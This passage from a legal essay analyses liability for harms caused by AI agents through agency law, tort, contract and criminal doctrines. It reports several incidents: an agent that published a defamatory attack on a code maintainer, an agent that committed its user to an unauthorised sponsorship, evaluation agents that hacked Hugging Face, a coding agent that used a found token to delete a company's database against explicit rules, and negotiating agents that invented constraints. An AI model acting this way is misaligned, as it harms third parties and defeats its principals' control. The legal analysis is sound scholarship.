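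Other courts focus less on the employee's purpose and more on the risks that come with the job. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a Coast Guard seaman came back drunk to his ship, which was in a drydock for repairs. On his way aboard he opened valves that let water into the dock's tanks, and nobody could explain why. The ship slid off its supports and damaged the dock. The government had to pay because drunken sailors crossing a drydock are a characteristic risk of running ships. The Supreme Court of Canada used a similar test in *Bazley v. Curry* (1999), where a care home employee had sexually abused children. It held the home liable because the home had put the man in a parent's position, which greatly increased the risk of abuse. In a companion case, the court did not hold a children's club liable for abuse by its programme director, since the club's own activities took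 place in public and in groups.

In Britain, an organisation is vicariously liable only if the wrong is so closely connected with what the worker was authorised to do that a court can fairly regard it as done in the course of the job. *Morrison* (2020) concerned Andrew Skelton, an auditor at a supermarket chain who had a grudge against his employer. The company gave him its payroll data to pass on to outside auditors, and he also put the details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. The Supreme Court held that the company was not vicariously liable, because Skelton was pursuing a personal vendetta rather than doing the company's business. In *BXB*, an elder of a Jehovah's Witnesses congregation raped one of its members at his home. The court found that his role was enough like employment for vicarious liability to be possible, but that the rape was not closely enough connected with his duties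 as an elder.

It is hard to say what would count as a frolic for an AI agent, which has no private life and no grudges in the ordinary sense. The legal scholar David Vladeck, whom Huberman cites, warns that the agency relationship may break down when a machine decides for itself what to do. Lior disagrees, arguing that an AI system cannot go on a frolic because it exists only to serve its principal. In Lior's view, its typical fault is "excessive loyalty", going to extreme lengths to complete its task, so everything it does is within the scope of its employment.

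If courts adopted Vladeck's worry as a rule, it would remove liability whenever an agent did what people buy agents to do. Lior's argument fits the specialised systems of 2020 better than a general-purpose agent that can rewrite its own personality file, as MJ Rathbun could. Huberman takes a middle position, asking which risks are characteristic of the task. A self-driving car that crosses the centre line is within the scope of its deployment. Huberman borrows the example of a car programmed to experiment with saving energy, which starts its engine in a closed garage to recharge the battery and kills someone with carbon monoxide. This may be outside the scope, because it is not an ordinary driving accident.

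Huberman's test has the advantage of not requiring anyone to work out what the agent wanted. It probably places MJ Rathbun's attack within the scope of deployment. An agent that offers code to strangers will have some of it rejected, and if it also has orders to respond and to blog, an aggressive public response is one of the risks. The result under *Morrison* is less clear, because the post read like a personal vendetta but the agent had no private life separate from its deployment.

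The answer also depends on how broadly a court describes the risk. "Publishing something unfair about a maintainer" sounds characteristic of MJ Rathbun's assignment, while "researching a volunteer's personal history to accuse him of prejudice" sounds less so. If a court describes the risk broadly enough, almost any harm could count as characteristic of a general-purpose agent's assignment.

### Yao's three types of interaction

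Yao hopes to settle such questions by examining how the human and the agent interact. Yao borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people act together when their plans interlock, so that each intends to reach the goal partly through what the other does. Yao does not think current AI systems really share plans with anyone, but they behave enough as if they did that users come to rely on them. Harm tends to occur where the agent's actions do not match the user's plan.

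Yao distinguishes three types of interaction: pure tool use, collaborative planning and autonomous drift. Collaborative planning appears twice in the table below because either side may carry out the plan.

| Interaction | What happens | Body of law | Who is likely to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | The user controls each step and decides what to do with the output | Ordinary product law | The developer, if the tool is defective |
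| Collaborative planning, agent acts | The user sets a goal and the agent chooses the steps | Employee-contractor test | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the harmful step |
| Collaborative planning, human acts | The agent gives advice and the human follows it | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The human or the developer, depending on whether the system disclosed its uncertainty |
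| Autonomous drift | The agent adopts a new aim without checking with the user | Frolic and detour, then strict product liability | The developer |

Yao's example of a human following an agent's advice is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The example of drift comes from lawsuits against Character Technologies, a chatbot company. In Yao's version, a companion chatbot gradually begins to encourage a vulnerable user to self-harm without being asked.

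A single incident can include several types, so Yao would have courts classify the harmful step and not the whole episode. They would use the interaction log, a timestamped record of instructions, tool calls and intermediate steps, to answer four questions:

1. Does the log contain a goal set by a human?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
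3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without asking for confirmation? A step is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, has legal consequences or falls outside the user's ordinary environment.

If the harmful step was an unauthorised means to the user's goal, the employee-contractor test applies. If the step did not serve that goal, or if the agent pursued a new final aim that it never put to the user, the case counts as drift. An agent should ask before crossing a high-risk boundary, but crossing one does not change how the case is classified.

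For example, Sebastian Heyneman's agent agreed to a sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs. The sponsorship was a means to his goal of speaking or holding meetings at Davos, but he had not authorised it, so the case counts as collaborative planning under the second question. The commitment was also high-risk, and the agent made it without asking him. Yao concludes that a general request for meetings should not authorise a five-figure payment. Responsibility would probably fall on whoever built or deployed an agent that could negotiate without a spending cap or an approval step. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given it blanket authority to pay.

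MJ Rathbun is harder to classify. Yao treats the assignment as collaborative planning, the writing of the attack as a shift towards drift, and its publication without review as collaborative planning again. The operator's liability would depend on how much autonomy they had knowingly granted and whether they had ignored warning signs. Much therefore depends on whether the attack served the operator's end, and the agent itself may have written the evidence. The attack could look like drift unless the agent had recorded "put public pressure on the maintainer" as a subgoal of getting its code accepted, in which case the attack would be a means to the operator's end.

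Yao notes that the parties most likely to face liability often keep the logs, and proposes that courts treat missing or selective records as evidence against whoever controlled the logging. Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard would require developers to keep logs, have the agent ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, show when it is uncertain, and check regularly that it is still pursuing the user's goal. Coding agents such as Claude Code already ask permission before some technically risky steps, and Yao would extend this to legally risky ones, such as publishing factual claims about a person. Switching an agent to autonomous mode could increase the user's share of the blame, but permission to "send replies autonomously" would not cover defamation. Yao has not yet tested the framework against decided cases and notes that users may come to approve everything out of habit.

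The comparison with contractors is the weakest part. When a client escapes liability for a plumber's mistake, the victim can still sue the plumber, who probably has insurance and has priced it into the job. The rule determines which of two people should pay. An AI agent cannot be sued, so if its user escapes liability in the same way, the victim loses the only obvious defendant. The comparison with a frolic has the same weakness, because an employee on a frolic remains personally liable.

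Yao would hold the developer or deployer liable when the user is not, but this does not follow from contractor law. A shop that sells a plumber a wrench is not normally liable for the plumber's carelessness. The developer's liability has to come from product law, which compensates victims only if the product is defective and the company is solvent. Yao concedes that victims may need insurance or compensation funds when the liable party cannot pay. In the Shambaugh case, the user was also the deployer, so excusing that person as a client would achieve little if they were still liable as the deployer. In California, a user who argued that the agent had gone on a frolic would also come close to the defence of autonomous operation that AB 316 forbids.

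### Authority to make a contract

The Davos case is mainly about authority, meaning whether an agent's promise binds its principal. The law treats that question separately from liability for torts. The businessman had suffered no injury and wanted payment under an agreement. After Heyneman said that he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him from the event.

Actual authority is what the principal has told the agent it may do. Frankfurt Kurnit explains that this can be express, as in a command or a permission setting, or implied, as when a user has repeatedly let an agent handle similar purchases. Apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes because of something the principal has said or done. A company that puts an AI agent on its website may therefore have to honour a promise it told the agent not to make. A principal can also ratify an unauthorised deal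 by knowingly accepting its benefits.

Heyneman had not expressly authorized the agent to buy a sponsorship, and it is a stretch to infer that authority from a request for meetings. Apparent authority is more debatable. He had let the agent write to people on his behalf, but the agent's own assurance that it could agree to a price would not be enough, because the appearance of authority has to come from the principal. A businessman might also doubt that an assistant, human or artificial, could commit someone to such a large sum overnight. Heyneman eventually paid a much smaller amount, which looks more like a compromise than a ratification, though it is hard to be sure without the terms.

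The agent's lack of legal personality matters less in contract law than in tort. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" even if no human reviewed the terms. The Act does not require the program to consent to anything or owe anyone a duty.

A worker's authority to make commitments for a principal does not determine whether the principal is vicariously liable for harm the worker causes. A lawyer may have authority to settle a case for a client, but the client is not liable if the lawyer runs someone over on the way to court. Conversely, a delivery driver may have no authority to sign contracts, but the employer is liable for the driver's accidents, even when the driver is breaking company rules. A court could therefore find that Heyneman's agent had no authority to promise the money and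 still hold a principal liable for an unauthorised post like MJ Rathbun's.

The two doctrines overlap when an agent commits a tort through words. American law can make a principal liable for a fraudulent or defamatory statement if the agent appeared to be speaking for the principal. This rule would hardly help Shambaugh, because MJ Rathbun's blog showed no sign of a person behind it.

### Repairing the doctrine

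Lior would treat the human or company in charge of an AI system as its employer. The employer is in the best position to prevent harm, buy insurance and decide how much to use the system. Negligence mostly depends on whether someone took enough care on a particular occasion. Strict liability, which does not depend on fault, also gives the employer a reason to consider how often to run the system. For Lior, the employer is whoever was best able to monitor and guide the system. If a shopping centre's security robot runs over a small child, the centre is responsible because it chose the route and could watch the robot remotely. The robot's designer would share the liability if they had known about the defect and failed to fix it.

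The missing wrongdoer is not a problem for Lior, who calls the principal "primarily" rather than vicariously liable. The label matters in practice because a principal may be able to insure against vicarious liability but not against primary liability. It also leaves little of the employment analogy, because an employer's liability derives from an employee's wrong, whereas Lior's principal is liable without any wrong by the agent. Lior largely accepts this, arguing that strict liability is right even if one rejects the analogy.

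But if the principal can be liable even when the agent did nothing wrong, it is unclear which harms the principal must pay for. Suppose a pedestrian jumps in front of a self-driving car that has no time to brake. A human driver would not be liable, and neither would the driver's employer. Huberman objects that making the deployer pay for every such accident would impose a kind of absolute liability that is foreign to tort law.

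Huberman proposes judging the machine's outward behaviour as if a person had acted. Under this test, a self-driving car that misses a stop sign and hits someone has acted negligently if a reasonable driver would have seen the sign and avoided the collision. Huberman borrows a comparison from the legal scholar Ryan Abbott. If a crane operator drops a steel frame in the wrong place and hits a passer-by, a court asks whether the operator was careless, but if the crane tips over, the court looks for a defect in the crane. Abbott compares a computer that operates the crane and drops the frame in the wrong place to the careless operator, not the defective crane.

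In this scheme machines are "pure legal agents". Their actions have legal consequences for their deployers, but they have no rights or liabilities themselves. Employment normally requires the worker's consent, and agency law imposes duties of loyalty because human agents have interests of their own. Huberman argues that machines have no such interests, so neither requirement serves a purpose. At least in theory, an employer can usually reclaim damages from a careless employee, but a deployer would have nobody comparable to pursue. Huberman calls the arrangement a legal fiction and makes no claim about whether machines have minds.

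This is the most convincing of the proposed fixes for ordinary accidents, because it applies the same test to a machine as to the person it replaces. It also spares victims an expensive search for software defects. It works less well for torts that depend on a state of mind. An American politician who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and outward behaviour alone may not show what a machine "knew". Huberman also leaves open whether the user or the company that distributed the machine should count as the deployer.

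O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, warn that increasingly capable AI agents may do things that would be illegal if a human did them. They propose giving these agents legal duties and designing them to obey. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies "legal actorship" without legal personhood as the central innovation and compares it to the status of certain entities in Spanish law that lack legal personality.

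O'Keefe argued against relying on vicarious liability in an earlier blog post, *Law-Following AI 4* (Cullen, 2022), signed with a first name only. When a human employee breaks the law, both the employee and the employer are liable. If only the principal is liable, an AI agent faces fewer constraints than a human in the same job. A capable agent that wants to protect its principal might also find it easier to hide a violation than to avoid one. An agent that can predict its principal's liability must already be able to tell which acts are unlawful, so requiring it not to commit them would be simpler.

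If AI agents had legal duties, they could commit the wrong that vicarious liability requires. If MJ Rathbun had owed Shambaugh a duty not to defame him, it would have breached that duty, and a court could have based the operator's liability on that breach. The court would still need to decide whether the operator was more like an employer or a client, and whether the attack was within the scope of the work. The agent would also have no money to pay damages itself. The duty would mainly serve to prevent harm, and whether it did would depend on whether developers can make agents obey the law reliably when nobody is checking.

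*How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests giving each AI agent its own limited-liability company, an "A-corp", which could own assets and appear in court. The law might eventually require one for anyone who deploys a capable agent. This would restore the comparison with contractors, because the victim could sue the A-corp just as the flooded neighbour sues the plumber. But limited liability normally protects a company's owners, and the A-corp itself might have little money. The paper therefore allows for stronger vicarious liability, or even unlimited liability, if experience shows a need for it. Without such a rule or compulsory insurance, a company whose only asset was MJ Rathbun might have had no money to pay Shambaugh.

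## The instrument rule: acting through a tool or an innocent agent

A vicarious liability claim requires a wrong by the agent, and an AI agent may be unable to commit one. The instrument rule avoids this problem by treating whatever an instrument does as the act of the person using it, so the instrument itself need not have done anything wrong. For example, someone who throws a brick through a window is responsible for breaking it. Criminal courts apply the same reasoning to innocent agents, people who carry out someone else's crime without being guilty of it themselves.

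### Poison and air freight

In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a vial of poison and said it was medicine. The nurse did not use it, but her own five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder because the law treated the boy's act as the mother's.

The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *11.3 Innocent agency*, a guide to the country's federal criminal code, sets out what a prosecutor must prove today. The defendant must have procured, or intentionally brought about, another person's conduct. That conduct, alone or combined with the defendant's own, must be conduct that would have been an offence if the defendant had done it all personally. The defendant must also have had the mental state the offence requires. For example, someone who intends to keep another person's goods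 and tricks a "dupe" into fetching them from a storeroom commits theft when the dupe collects them. The prosecution does not have to prove that the dupe was innocent.

*Michael* fits the first requirement a little awkwardly, since the mother did not intend the boy to do anything. She intended the baby's death, and it made no difference that it came about by another route. Likewise, a user who tells an AI agent to drain a stranger's bank account and leaves the method to the agent has the same intention as a thief who plans every step. The rule still applies when the agent chooses the means, as long as the user's goal is criminal.

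In *White v Ridley* (1978), White arranged for an airline to fly a box to Australia without telling it that the box contained cannabis. He then tried to call off the shipment, but the airline carried it anyway. A majority of the High Court of Australia upheld his conviction for importing the drug. Justice Gibbs said that people who change their minds must cancel the plan in time and take reasonable steps to undo what they have started, and that White's message to the airline was not enough. Justice Stephen asked whether the message had broken the causal link between White's original request and the flight.

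White was guilty even though he no longer had the box and could not make the airline obey him. If a user set an AI agent to work on a fraud and later typed "stop", but the agent carried on, the user might likewise have to do more, such as cancelling its passwords or warning the target.

American federal law has a similar rule. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), a person who "willfully causes an act to be done" is punishable as a principal if the act would have been a federal offence had that person or someone else done it directly. Section 2.06(2)(a) of the Model Penal Code, which many states have drawn on, covers a defendant who causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in the prohibited conduct. The defendant must have the culpability the offence requires, which may be recklessness. The federal provision mentions only an act, but the Model Penal Code and the Australian code both require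 another person, and an AI agent is not one.

### Control over the crime

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, also refers to a person. Article 25(3)(a) covers anyone who commits a crime alone, jointly with another or "through another person", even if that other person is not criminally responsible. The court's judges have interpreted this using a German theory, associated mainly with the legal scholar Claus Roxin, that the perpetrators of a crime are those who control whether and how it happens. People can have this control by committing the crime themselves or by performing an essential part of a shared plan. The "man behind" has it by dominating the will of the person who acts. He may use threats or deception, or run an organisation whose members are so replaceable that someone will always carry out the order.

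Domination by deception depends on knowing more than the person who acts. The mother in *Michael* knew, unlike the boy, that the vial contained poison. A loose instruction can reverse this, because the user may know only the goal while the agent's logs record every step towards a crime. Domination through an organisation does not cover a loose instruction either, because the leader must have ordered the crime, even though an AI agent may be as obedient and replaceable as a soldier.

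Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, objects to treating AI systems as the "other person". Several scholars have compared an AI system to an innocent agent, but Coco argues that it "is not being used 'like an instrument'; it is an instrument." Its user is therefore a direct perpetrator, like someone who pulls a trigger. In Coco's example, a specialist who corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it will mistake hospitals for military targets would be directly responsible for the attacks that follow.

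Coco admits that the distinction has little practical effect because the human is a perpetrator either way, which seems right for the Rome Statute. Coco's reading is more useful under the Model Penal Code, where it avoids pretending that software is a person. But even in Coco's example, enemy soldiers unwittingly launch the corrupted system, so the specialist also acts through innocent people in the ordinary sense.

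### A lawful goal and a criminal means

Each of these rules attributes an act to the user, but the user must personally have the mens rea. In *Saunders and Archer*, a sixteenth-century case that Joshua Krook retells in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple and she passed it to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murdering the child because he had meant to kill his wife. The law can transfer an intention from one victim to another only if the defendant had that intention to begin with.

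Krook's first scenario concerns a user with no criminal intention. The user tells an agent "make me lots of money", and the agent designs an illegal pyramid scheme. It hires people online to set up a company and organise meetings, and the scheme is running within weeks. The user is shocked to find out. Small changes to the story would change the user's position:

| User's state of mind | Variation on the story | Likely criminal liability |
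|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The user asks for a pyramid scheme | Guilty, as if the user had run it personally |
| Knowledge | The user reads the plan, understands it and lets the agent proceed | Guilty of offences for which knowledge is enough |
| Recklessness | The agent attempted fraud last time, and the user restarts it without safeguards | Guilty only of offences for which recklessness is enough, which usually excludes fraud |
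| Negligence | The user never considers the risk but should have | Guilty only of the few offences that punish carelessness |
| No fault | The user took every reasonable precaution | Not guilty, unless the offence requires no fault |

Recklessness under the Model Penal Code means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A court can consider the decision to start the agent as well as the moment of harm, so a user with a lawful goal can still be guilty of some crimes. If someone let an agent operate heavy machinery after several near misses and the agent killed a worker, a manslaughter charge would be plausible. But the user must have been aware of the risk, and it is unclear how specific that awareness would have to be. A user might know that AI agents sometimes misbehave without knowing that this one might start a pyramid scheme.

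International courts differ on whether recklessness is enough to convict. Coco describes a general who deploys an autonomous weapon in a city, knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before. The weapon destroys a school. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the war crime of attacking civilians. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and the International Criminal Court has required something close to certainty about the outcome. The general might be guilty under the tribunal's approach but not under the court's.

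A user can also acquire a guilty mind after the agent has started. In the English case *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. He was guilty of arson because he did nothing about a fire he had accidentally started. A user who discovered the pyramid scheme and left it running would be in a similar position.

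Deliberate ignorance can sometimes take the place of knowledge, but American federal law requires the defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent not to ask before responding, which might count as such a step, but there is no evidence that the operator thought an attack on Shambaugh was likely.

### Hacking that nobody intended

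In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, refers to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that neither civil nor criminal hacking laws are well equipped to deal with agents, even though an agent's actions are not independent of its creators.

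Transferring intent, as in *Saunders and Archer*, would not solve this. OpenAI presumably meant its agents to attack the evaluation's own targets, but breaking into a system with permission is not a crime, so there was no criminal intention to transfer to Hugging Face.

Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that an advocacy group has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group wants an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". The law applies to people who act "knowingly", so the court may face the same difficulty. Johnson (2026) concludes in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing law may offer no clear answer. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be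 held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking.

### Natural and probable consequences

In 2010, the criminal law scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed models for assigning criminal liability when intent is missing. The first treats an AI system as an innocent agent. The second covers programmers and users who did not plan the offence but should have foreseen it as a "natural and probable consequence" of their conduct. In Hallevy's example, an autopilot instructed to protect its mission kills the human pilot when the pilot tries to turn back because of a storm.

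Under the model, someone who had no criminal plan and was merely careless is guilty only if the law punishes carelessness for that offence. Someone who planned one crime, such as a robbery, is also liable for a further crime the machine commits along the way, as though they had intended it. The model therefore extends liability mostly for users who were already planning a crime, and does little to cover a user who only wanted to make money, because fraud and hacking normally can't be committed through carelessness. Hallevy also had in mind people who were closely involved in the system's daily operation, and a user who gives loose instructions usually isn't.

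The part about further crimes has also lost legal support. Krook relies on a similar English rule, under which someone who joined in one crime was liable for another they had foreseen as possible. The UK Supreme Court abandoned this rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), holding that foresight is only evidence of intention. The Model Penal Code had already rejected liability for natural and probable consequences, and California abolished it for murder in 2018.

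The remaining cases are those that Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch called "hard AI crimes" in their 2019 article *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, where an AI system does something that looks like a crime but nobody can trace it to a culpable person. Abbott and Sarch concluded that punishing the AI system itself was a coherent idea, but they preferred modest changes to the law. These included new offences of negligence in designing, testing or operating AI systems, and penalties for designated people who neglect a legal duty to supervise one.

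The *AI Crime* project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law takes a similar view of whom to punish. It places AI agents in a new category between persons and things. Like young children, they may act intentionally without being culpable, but unlike children, they can be built with a mechanism for obeying the law. The project proposes punishing people who fail to include such a mechanism or who delegate carelessly.

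The comparison with children helps explain the gap. If the mother in *Michael* had not planned to kill anyone, and the nurse had left a dangerous bottle within the boy's reach, nobody would have been guilty of murder. A court would have asked whether the nurse had been criminally careless. Under the proposed negligence offences, courts would apply the same test to people who leave an AI agent with dangerous tools.

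### Hiring people who don't know

Krook is most concerned about AI agents that hire people. On the website RentAHuman, agents can advertise physical jobs. One listing asked for somebody to meet the agent's user outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. Krook imagines an agent splitting up a bank robbery in the same way among people who don't need to know about it. One person rents a van, another drives it and a third teaches the user to pick locks.

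If the user asked for a robbery, then under the usual rule the user is guilty and the helpers are innocent agents, unless they knew or deliberately avoided finding out. But if the user only asked for money, the AI agent is in the mother's position in *Michael*, directing people who do not understand what they are part of. The AI agent cannot be guilty, so it may be that no one in the chain has a guilty mind.

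In Krook's second scenario, the user is anonymous, perhaps hidden behind a shell company. The helper may be the only person the police can find, which gives them a reason to look for a way to blame the helper. The hidden user may be fully guilty, so the problem is one of proof. In the third, a user instructs a team of agents, which recruit more agents and people in separate branches, like the cells of a terrorist organisation. A user who built the network for crime is still guilty, but if the goal was lawful, each extra layer makes it harder to show that the user knew what was happening at the bottom.

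Krook adds two more scenarios, a deliberately criminal user and a group of users, and assesses four parties in each of the five. Krook counts one clear finding of liability among the 20 results, ten that depend on what the party knew or intended, and nine findings of no liability. This count overstates the gap, because five of the nine concern the AI agent itself, which could not be liable on any facts, and because a victim needs only one liable party.

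Krook would make users and helpers strictly liable for commonly known risks. That seems harsh on the helpers. A driver who collects a van usually knows only what the job listing said, and the plan may depend on the driver not knowing more.

### A program's output as its user's act

Civil law often does not require a guilty mind, so the instrument rule can apply more widely there. For example, section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act recognises contracts made by programs. The Act's official commentary explains that a program is a tool with no will of its own, so the people who use it are generally responsible for the results. The drafters also foresaw in 1999 that programs might one day learn from experience and devise new instructions for themselves, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition of an "electronic agent" if that happened.

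Treating an AI agent as a tool is stricter on its user than ordinary agency law, because the user cannot argue that the tool exceeded its authority. If Sebastian Heyneman's agent was just a tool, its agreement to the Davos sponsorship was his, as if he had typed it himself. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, avoid this result by reading the Act as binding people only when the system acts within its authorised scope. The federal E-SIGN Act similarly recognises a contract made by a program only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person, but it does not define when that is so. Both laws therefore leave room to argue about whether a deal as surprising as Heyneman's binds him.

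In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal applied similar reasoning to a chatbot's false statement. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It said that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but another page of the website ruled out claims after travel. The tribunal called the airline's attempt to blame the chatbot "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

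The tribunal in *Moffatt* had to decide whose statement it was and whether the airline had been careless. The instrument rule applies only to the first question. It would still help Shambaugh, because treating MJ Rathbun as a tool would make the operator the publisher of its post. *Moffatt* only modestly supports this, since it was a small claim whose outcome does not bind other courts, and the chatbot was answering customers on the airline's own website.

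### Whose knowledge counts

Some civil rules depend on what a person knew, and the Singapore Court of Appeal applied one to a program in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where the trading firm B2C2 used a program to set its prices. B2C2's founder, Maxime Boonen, had written the program to offer ether at an extreme price of 10 bitcoin each whenever it lacked the data to calculate a normal price. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine removed most of the other offers from the exchange. Quoine's software then automatically bought ether for some customers who had traded with borrowed money, paying about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

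Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had been mistaken, but that defence depended partly on whether B2C2 knew about the mistake. No one at B2C2 had been watching the trades, so the majority looked at what Boonen, the programmer, knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had chosen the extreme price as a precaution, not to exploit someone's mistake, so the majority held that the trades were valid. Judge Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he believed such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

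The majority's approach depended on the program being deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input. But determinism alone does not make the programmer's knowledge a good guide. A developer can set a language model to always give the same answer to the same prompt, and its user may still not know what that answer will be. Boonen's knowledge was informative because he chose the price that caused the trouble himself.

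When an AI agent chooses its own means, there may be no person who knew the relevant facts. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy used camera lenses cheaply. The agent finds a $4,500 lens listed for $45, records in its log that the price is probably a typing error, and buys it. If an employee had done this, the law would generally treat the employee's knowledge as the employer's, and the seller could probably escape the sale. Under the majority's approach in *Quoine*, the sale might stand because the user didn't know about the error when giving the instruction or when the agent made the purchase, which would leave the seller worse off than if the buyer had used an employee.

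A court could avoid this by treating information in the agent's log as the user's knowledge, much as it treats an employee's knowledge as the employer's. The court would then be relying on the log to record accurately why the agent acted. Mance's test avoids that problem because it depends on what a reasonable person would have concluded from the transaction. It seems better suited to agents, although it gives traders less certainty that an automated deal will stand. The trial judge in *Quoine* left open how the law should treat a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own.

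### Intent without a mind

Where human intent is missing, Gervais and Nay would change how courts think about intent. They argue that the law has never treated intent simply as a fact about someone's inner life. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), the court made a man sell his farm because he had appeared serious when he signed the agreement, even though he claimed he was joking. Courts also convict companies, which have no minds, by attributing employees' knowledge or intentions to the company.

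Gervais and Nay therefore ask whether treating an AI agent's conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of a particular legal rule. The responsibility would still belong to humans. They suggest five factors:

- how much initiative the system shows
- whether it persists with a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design encourages people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
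- how risky the setting is

The same conduct could count as intentional in a negligence or product liability case without satisfying the requirements of a crime.

To test persistence, researchers asked an agent to build a small web server while they introduced problems such as missing software and incorrect file permissions. In 50 trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. The researchers also ran 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence. The agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions, and every negotiation ended in an agreement.

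The negotiations are the more relevant evidence because they show agents choosing dishonest means that nobody requested. A company that knows about such results will find it harder to say it was unaware of the risk when its own negotiating agent lies. This strengthens the case for finding the company reckless, an approach Gervais and Nay prefer to Hallevy's suggestion of punishing the AI system. They would also consider offences that punish the creation of serious risks before any harm occurs, but they want criminal law to remain a last resort.

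Their list of factors is less convincing. Initiative and persistence can be evidence of purposeful conduct, but the opacity of a system or the riskiness of its setting is not. Opacity and risk are reasons to make someone pay even when the evidence of intent is weak. A court that found intent mainly because nobody could explain a system's behaviour would come close to imposing strict liability without admitting it.

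### The FTC chairman's view of tools

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. At a Reuters event in September 2026, he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). Zweifel-Keegan quotes him as saying that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Ferguson also said that when companies had claimed a system was out of human control, the audit trails later showed that it was following instructions.

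That argument works well for an agent that follows instructions, but less well for one that departs from them. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, had trouble with a login credential. According to Brinsa, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database and backups in about nine seconds, breaking explicit safety rules PocketOS had given it. Brinsa argues that the agent never exceeded the access it had received. But leaving a token in an unrelated file is closer to failing to secure it than to granting the agent access. PocketOS may have been careless with the token, but it did not tell the agent to delete anything.

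Ferguson can largely ignore this difficulty because the FTC's main powers over unfair and deceptive practices do not generally require proof of intent. A prosecutor who had to prove intentional hacking would need to address it. Ferguson's remarks describe how he plans to enforce existing law, and no court has adopted them as a rule about AI agents.

Calling an agent a tool also does not mean that its maker is always responsible. In 2024, Ferguson dissented when the FTC took action against Rytr, whose AI writing service could generate fake consumer reviews. He argued that the provider of a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to break the law. The FTC withdrew its order in December 2025. On Ferguson's view, responsibility falls first on whoever gave the tool its instructions. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had both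 built the agents and set them to work, so there was no separate customer to hold responsible.

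## Command responsibility: the power to prevent or punish

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, military commanders can go to prison for subordinates' crimes that they did not order, intend or take part in. They are liable if they had the power to prevent or punish the crimes, knew or should have known about them, and did too little. The instrument rule requires a court to find somebody who meant the act to happen, but under command responsibility the court can look instead for somebody who could have stopped the act or dealt with the culprits afterwards. There is usually such a person behind an AI agent.

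Command responsibility applies only to international crimes such as war crimes and genocide, so it would not cover a defamatory blog post or a break-in at a software company. But it is the most developed legal definition of control as a power to prevent harm, and some American rules about company executives resemble it.

### Yamashita, Čelebići and Bemba

General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of the Japanese army in the Philippines in October 1944, shortly before American forces landed. Over the following months, Japanese troops murdered and raped civilians on a huge scale, especially in Manila. An American military commission sentenced Yamashita to death for failing to control them. He was not charged with ordering the atrocities or even knowing about them, and his lawyers argued that the American attack had cut his communications.

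The US Supreme Court let the sentence stand without reviewing the evidence against Yamashita (*In re Yamashita*, 1946). It held that the law of war requires commanders to take measures within their power and appropriate in the circumstances to protect civilians and prisoners. Justice Frank Murphy argued in dissent that American forces had done everything they could to destroy Yamashita's control over his troops and were now punishing him for having lost it.

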